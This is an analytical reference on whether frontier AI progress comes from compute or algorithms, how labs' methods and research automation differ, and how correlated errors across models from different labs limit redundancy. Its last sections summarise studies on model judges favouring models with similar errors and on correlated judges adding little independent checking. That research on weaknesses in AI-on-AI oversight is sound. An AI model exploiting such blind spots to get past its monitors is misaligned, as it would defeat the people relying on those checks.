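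ln[*y* / (1 − *y*)] = β₀ + β log₁₀ *c* + δ + ν + ε.

Here *y* is a model's score, with an allowance for lucky guesses, so the left side is the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly. β₀ is a constant. The other terms divide up the credit for the score:

- β log₁₀ *c* is the effect of training compute, *c*.
- δ is the progress that all developers share from one period to the next. The data cover three periods of nine to twelve months.
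- ν is a developer's own advantage, meaning how much better its models do than small developers' models with the same compute in the same period.
- ε is whatever remains, such as a model's speciality, the way its makers fine-tuned it, or luck.

β came out at 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing the other terms by β converts them into compute too. Shared progress between the first period and the last came to 0.69, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. In other words, a lab in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute as a lab in late 2024 to reach the same score.

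All of this gain appears by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, when the factor was already 7.8. Growing secrecy might have stopped shared progress after that. But the estimates are rough enough to hide some further gain, and the mix of models in the data may have changed.

Frontier scores rose mainly because of compute. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. On the regression's scale, that is a rise of 2.5. A roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%.

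Some developers had an advantage of their own. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models that used 60 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Differences between developers explain 14–18% of the variation in scores, and compute explains 32%.

The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The regression estimates OpenAI's advantage over small developers at about tenfold, but the standard error is so large that the usual 95% range runs from about one-fifth to more than 500 times. The figures for Anthropic and xAI are similar and about as uncertain. The study therefore can't show whether any of these three labs had a better method than the other two.

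Efficiency also varied widely between models from the same company. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for company and date. That is more than the 26-fold gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek. Some of this variation must come from models tuned for particular tasks, but it suggests that a company doesn't apply one method to all its models.

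### What the regression misses

Some of the advantage that the regression attributes to a developer may come from another company's model, or from an earlier model of its own. The smallest model from a main developer to score at least 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan-UL2, the first model to reach that score. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original on 94 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training 4 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. This is close to the 2.5 × 10²¹ in the dataset, so the dataset seems to leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, so part of Microsoft's advantage probably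 comes from OpenAI.

The regression also estimates a single fixed advantage for each developer over the whole period. If a lab discovers something and its rivals copy it six months later, most of the gain ends up in the terms for shared progress and individual models. A temporary lead like the one OpenAI gained with o1 would hardly count as the company's own.

The main results come from one benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the hardest level of MATH, shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5, and the gap between models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering.

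They also relied on outside estimates for the training compute of large closed models. When they dropped the 16 models with such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4.5 as the best model. Compute still contributed the most to the rise in frontier scores, but its contribution fell from about four times that of shared progress to about twice.

### Kaplan's case for algorithms

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped work out the formulas behind regressions like this one, recently seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress, meaning anything that gets more ability from the same compute, has dominated the gains of recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan says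 public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that the total includes post-training. A commenter there points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using loss to set common limits on development. Loss is the average next-token penalty from pretraining, so, as Kaplan objected, it misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses:

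| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss but beats GPT-4o by only 10 points. Scores also rise from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet, with hardly any change in loss.

The table explains much of the apparent conflict. Mertens and colleagues left out o1 and o3 and ended with GPT-4.5, which improved largely through bigger pretraining. When they added the reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Kaplan is describing a period when many of the gains came after pretraining.

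Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's loss figures. They changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so he infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. If so, the labs made many of their recent gains at the stage where Sutskever expects them to differ most. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and tested the models on a small sample.

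*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The loss figures alone don't show whether OpenAI used more compute, better data or a better design.

Errors in the compute estimates could explain more of the disagreement. The dataset that Mertens and colleagues used puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, forty times the limit that Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of that estimate, compute's contribution to the rise in frontier scores would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, with the regression's coefficients unchanged.

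It may be impossible to divide the credit cleanly between ideas and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture of experts cuts the cost of a small training run by 10% but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab would need both the idea and the compute to get the full gain. The regression assumes that shared progress helps every model by the same factor, so it would credit much of this gain to compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute became more valuable over time. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the data were too noisy to show whether the rise was real.

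Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The regression counts only the compute that went into the finished model, but labs also use a lot of it on experiments to find better algorithms. A lab could have better algorithms because it has more chips to run those experiments, in which case both accounts would be largely right.

### Whether the gains are shared or private

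Algorithmic progress may be known to every lab or to only one, and a lab's loss curve can look the same either way. If most of this progress is shared, Kaplan's claim fits a field whose methods are converging, but if most of it is private, the labs' methods are diverging.

Public knowledge alone is enough to make training much more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave the same improvement as 12 times the compute, and six years of better model design gave the same improvement as 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times the compute.

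In this experiment, data made more difference than model design. Labs usually keep their data hidden, which makes it harder to judge how alike they are from open-weight models. Two labs could share every visible part and still use different data. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less than small ones, and that better designs matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

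*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts started in 2024, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have benefited from the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, about a year apart. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025.

If the rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's reasoning within two weeks is also true, Anthropic knew the idea long before it got the full benefit from it. It may have lacked the chips, practice tasks or know-how to use the method at scale. On this reading, the labs followed the same path at different times, and for a year they looked more different than they were. But the data are sparse, and two different changes could each have doubled the speed of progress.

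Anthropic clearly believes it has methods worth hiding. In autumn 2026 it let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic had credited the gains of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to human research whose details it called "research-sensitive". But rivals may be hiding the same discoveries.

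The advantage a lab gets from a secret depends on how long the secret lasts. If a lab's private discoveries double its efficiency every six months and rivals learn each one three months later, the rivals are always behind by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4. If each discovery stays secret for two years, they are behind by a factor of 16. The short catch-up times of recent years suggest a gap closer to 1.4, at least for discoveries that show up in benchmark scores.

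### Labs that bet on other methods

Some start-ups are trying what LeCun says no big lab can risk. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates when six new labs will first have a frontier model. In its forecasts, a model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five of a recognised index or, if the lab hasn't released it, if independent experts and reporters credibly place it at that level. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

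| Lab | Founder and earlier employer | Approach | Raised so far | Median date of frontier model (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (Google, OpenAI) | Undisclosed | about $8 billion | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin (Google DeepMind) | Open-weight language models | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
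| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati (OpenAI) | Language models and tools for adapting them | over $2 billion | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (Google DeepMind) | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean (Google) | Automated research, probably using other labs' models | First round still open | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
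| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) | World models | about $1 billion | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

AMI differs most clearly from the frontier labs. A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details that nobody can foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each scene into a representation and predicts the next representation instead. If *E* is the network that makes representations, *P* the one that predicts them, *x* the present scene, *a* an action and *y* the scene that follows, training reduces

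‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖².

The network could bring the error to zero without learning anything useful by giving every scene the same representation, so training needs an extra rule or mechanism to prevent this. To plan, the system tries out different actions in *P* and picks those that should bring it closest to a goal.

LeCun got his best-known results with this method at Meta. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. That shows the method can work, but not that it can match language models at programming or mathematics. FutureSearch expects AMI to have only about 0.028 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2028, the least of the six.

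Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, wants Ineffable's systems to learn from their own experience, and calls human data a fossil fuel. The approach follows AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, but it started from a network already trained on trillions of tokens, many of them from human writing. Ineffable wants to skip that pretraining, but most useful work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of Go, so people have to decide what to reward and build environments in which a system can practise.

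Ineffable has no product yet. Its investors include Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI fund, and it plans to use a large cluster of Nvidia chips on Google's cloud. Chip and cloud companies will evidently fund an unusual method, at least when it runs on their hardware.

Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can say how different its method is. The lab has about 50 staff and no products. Nvidia invested $5 billion in it in July 2026 and gave it priority access to its next generation of chips, which the two companies say will increase the lab's compute tenfold. FutureSearch has not seen any results from the lab, but gives it the earliest date of the six because of these resources.

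Thinking Machines and Reflection use more familiar methods. Thinking Machines has lost several of its founders. Its model Inkling, a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, ranked thirteenth on Artificial Analysis' index at its release. The company has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing from early 2027. Reflection rents its chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Its first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on the same index in October, when the fifth-ranked model scored 54.

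Of the six, only AMI and Ineffable have publicly committed themselves to a different basic method. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the two add up to about 0.19 gigawatts at the end of 2028, less than 2% of the ten gigawatts OpenAI plans for its Stargate data centres. Neither has a system anyone could use today to check a frontier model's work.

In its forecasts, FutureSearch measures these labs by tests designed largely for language models, and it acknowledges that AMI's success would "barely show up" on its measures. It also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has produced anything serious, which LeCun would dispute. A late date on its list may mean that a lab's method is bad, that the lab is short of money, or that it is working on something else.

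### When the models do the research

Each of the largest labs can use its own models to do research, which is a newer source of difference between them. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

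Anthropic produced the August figures by gathering about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 542 groups. One copy of Claude studied how staff did the tasks and another rated how far AI had automated them, so Claude was judging its own contribution. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

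Claude is better at carrying out research than at choosing it. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better in only about 20% of cases.

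This kind of automation could keep more knowledge inside each company. People who run experiments remember what failed and may take that experience to a rival, but when Claude runs them, fewer people learn the details and the records stay on Anthropic's computers. Faster research would also widen the gap between a lab and its rivals. In the earlier example, a three-month delay left rivals behind by a factor of 1.4. If the lab's research doubled in speed and rivals still needed three months to catch up, that factor would rise to 2.

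It isn't clear how much faster research has become. In March, Anthropic's staff typically guessed that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks was somewhat too high. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers. In one of Tadepalli's formulas, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With four times the labour and the same compute, research goes only about 2.1 times as fast, because researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas.

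Labs without enough chips to test all their ideas have to choose among them, and AI advice could make their choices more alike. The labs' models are trained on much the same papers and web pages, so they may suggest similar experiments. If five labs each picked one of ten ideas at random, the chance of all five picking the same one would be one in 10,000. If their models' advice gave each lab a 50% chance of picking one particular idea, the chance would rise to about one in 32. Some labs may even take advice from the same model. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that most people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models as part of a compute deal.

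Automation may also entrench the common method. Anthropic says that all current frontier models use the transformer, that ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is very good at this work. The more of it a lab can automate, the more development a new design needs to catch up with the transformer.

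Cheap research could also help unusual methods. In one safety project, Claude agents chose and ran their own experiments on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, using about $18,000 of compute. Two people had recovered 23% in a week. A small lab could use such agents to explore ideas that no big lab wants to pursue. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and testing an idea at that size still takes a large number of chips.

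CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that outsiders know about automated research mostly from what companies choose to release. Outsiders could still compare the labs' public models by giving each one the same hundred research problems and asking it several times to propose the next experiment for each. If Claude's proposals resemble GPT's as closely as they resemble Claude's other answers to the same problem, AI advice is likely to push the labs toward the same methods. If the two models' proposals are much less similar than that, each lab's models may be leading it in a different direction. The labs' internal models would be harder to compare, because they can also draw on years of private experiments.

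## Whether models from different labs fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers were asking whether separately built systems fail together. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used a simpler form on the A310, where two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. Few people outside safety-critical work could afford to write everything several times, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that AI has made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again.

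### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The technique relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked from the same specification to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any textbooks. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

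Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of an older, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so that would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Three or more failed together 704 times, when less than one such case would be expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

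Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the two used different overall algorithms. But the first program failed on every input where the second did.

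The longest program had only about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, so the numbers may not apply to large commercial systems. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it had examined one aspect of the technique, whether versions fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures.

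### Why teams with no contact fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*. If two teams have no contact, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that come up in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

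where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard.

| Inputs | Share | One team fails | Both teams fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| Other | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
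| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

The two teams fail together on 3.25% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. When the first team fails, there is a 55% chance that the input is one of the hard ones, which raises the second team's chance of failing from 10% to 32.5%. The error correlation is Var(θ)/[*p*(1 − *p*)] = 0.0225/0.09 = 0.25, even though the teams have no connection to each other.

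Adding teams to a majority vote helps only up to a point. The majority is wrong on 6.4% of these inputs with three teams and 6.0% with five. With seven it is wrong slightly more often, and with very many teams the rate rises back to 10%, because most teams fail on the hard inputs and adding more makes a wrong majority there more likely. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example in which seven versions do better than any larger number. In another of their examples, getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, though five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

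The formula gives an average over random pairs of teams. A particular pair can fail together less often than independent teams would, if each is strong where the other is weak.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Frontier labs share much more than a specification, so we should expect their models to fail together at least as much as the students' programs did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models, many of them commercial, answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the study took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

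HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so if two models both answered wrongly and chose among those options at random, they would agree a third of the time. In practice, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same developer agreed more, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a developer. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, and that this rises to 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. A customer who buys the best models from two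 companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Neither company had publicly described a connection. Agreement that close suggests a common origin or a mistake in the data more than it suggests two teams arriving at the same errors independently.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that uses all the questions and also takes account of how confident each model was. They called it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

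κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1),

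where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way.

Suppose two models are always fully confident and each answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. The agreement expected if they were independent, *c*_exp, is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 72% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 8%, their observed agreement, *c*_obs, is 0.80 and κ is about 0.42. κ would be 0 if they agreed exactly as often as independent models, and 1 if they always agreed.

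Goel and colleagues found that κ rises as models become more capable. They also had nine open-weight models grade, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

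### Why better models might share more errors

Some of the shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong. In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, which HELM uses, contain an error of some kind. When the answer key is wrong, all models that answer correctly are recorded as making the same error. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors, so measured agreement rises.

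Better models also miss mostly hard questions, and a hard question often has one tempting wrong answer. Shared tests could also make models fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on Eckhardt and Lee's model, examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but the versions less diverse. If every lab fixes the failures that the same benchmarks reveal, the remaining failures will tend to be the ones those benchmarks miss.

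The correlation between two models' errors can rise even as they fail together less often. Suppose two models always fail together on 5% of cases, which no benchmark covers. Benchmarks cover the rest, and each model fails independently on 5% of those. The models then fail together on 5.2% of all cases, and their error correlation is about 0.49. If both labs fix every failure the benchmarks cover, the models fail together on 5.0% of cases and the correlation is 1. Both models are better than before, but the second is now useless as a backup because it fails whenever the first does.

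### Forecasts and metaphors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares models' errors on forecasts rather than exam questions. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model's error was the probability it gave to "yes" minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74. The average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models seemed to know from training. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

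Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise, and cites typical correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. But this way of measuring errors produces high correlations even when forecasters' guesses are unrelated. Two people who said 40% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcomes would vary. If 30% of the questions resolve as "yes" and two forecasters make unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors still have a correlation of 0.84. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.21 to both sets of errors and each forecaster's guesses add 0.04, so the correlation is 0.21/0.25. The models' correlations therefore aren't strong evidence that they forecast alike. Comparing them with individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions would be more informative.

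Open-ended requests have no right answer, so similar answers to them can't be a shared mistake in the same sense, but they can show that models have the same habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and reported in detail on 25, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time said that time is a river, and a smaller group said that it is a weaver.

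Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison with random pairs because two answers about time will be closer to each other than to an answer about oxygen, even if they express different ideas. Using the original models' answers, they found that pairs with clearly different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70–0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs were above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

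When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% in the older data. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. They point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often people would do so when given the same request. They tried to collect human answers for a small comparison but didn't use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

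### What newer models show

Most of the models in the exam and forecasting studies are now well behind the frontier. Later measurements cover newer models but use different tasks, so they can't show whether correlations have risen.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems, and their results correlated at about 0.38 to 0.65. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Pairs from the same family were not detectably more alike than other pairs. Removing questions with suspect answer keys changed little, so bad keys don't explain the correlation.

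*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is more relevant to the use of one model to check another. It had models choose the better of two answers and recorded when each model chose wrongly. Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. When someone averages the scores of *n* judges with error correlation ρ, they are worth about

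*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The six frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they were worth about 1.9.

The errors of a frontier model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. A weaker model could therefore be a more independent check than a second frontier model. But weaker models also make more mistakes, and adding them as judges didn't always improve the majority vote. The experiment doesn't show why the frontier models shared more errors with each other.

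In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller group of 15, the average error correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Combining models from different companies thus reduced the correlation only slightly.

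All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1%. The pairwise correlations did not capture a set of problems that every model failed, much like the shared failures in the simple model of several labs near the start of this reference.

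The 5.2% may be too high. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, while DeepSeek reported 97.3% for R1 on problems from the same collection more than a year earlier. Chen had software compare each final answer with the key. If the software rejected correct answers because of how the models wrote them, or if the models ran out of space, some of the 17 failures would reflect flaws in the test. Even if all 17 failures are real, the 95% range is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

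How often models all fail together also depends heavily on the form of the question. No multiple-choice science question from GPQA was missed by all 52 models in one group. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, ten were missed by every model. This is partly because at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right option. If 52 models knew nothing and guessed among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. Multiple-choice tests are therefore a poor way to find blind spots that every model shares.

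*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found much more independence between two leading models, Claude and Gemini. It scored how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. The scores of eight models rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. These two models also deviated least, so their low correlation may mostly reflect noise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every pair of frontier models is equally alike.

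### What counts as independent

To say that models agree too much, researchers have to decide how much independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the conclusion depends on this baseline and on which models and questions are in the data. Their analysis uses the same two leaderboards as the earlier study, which Garg worked on with Kim.

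In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the correlation between two teams' failures depends on the baseline. Suppose each team fails on 10% of all inputs. Measured against that overall rate, their errors have a correlation of 0.25. But if we separate the hard inputs from the rest, their failures are independent within each group. Each team fails on 55% of the hard inputs, and both fail on 30.25%, which is 0.55². On the other inputs, each fails on 5% and both fail on 0.25%, which is 0.05².

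Jo and colleagues made this adjustment with a formula from educational testing:

P(model *j* is right on item *i*) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

In this formula, *s*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The paper estimates these values from the models' answers, then checks whether pairs of models still agree more than the formula predicts. When every item is assigned the same difficulty, the models appear strongly correlated. When difficulty can vary, most of the correlation on HELM disappears, and some correlations become slightly negative.

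This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the formula treats the questions in it as hard. The researchers also counted each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong answer that every model tends to choose is treated as a difficult option.

Their second experiment shows how this can hide real similarity when the data includes no other kinds of model for comparison. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share a lot of data and design, the models seemed almost independent. As the researchers added other companies' models, correlations appeared among OpenAI's models, because the questions they missed were no longer hard for every model in the data. Similarly, 40 programs of one type that predicted people's incomes seemed unrelated until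 the data included programs of other types.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independence. They recommend deciding in advance which causes of agreement the baseline should allow for, then checking whether the conclusion survives under other reasonable baselines. Their conclusion didn't survive this check on HELM, and they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all alike. Hugging Face's more varied models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families. Differences in subject strengths couldn't explain the clusters, so the researchers concluded that those models have some excess similarity.

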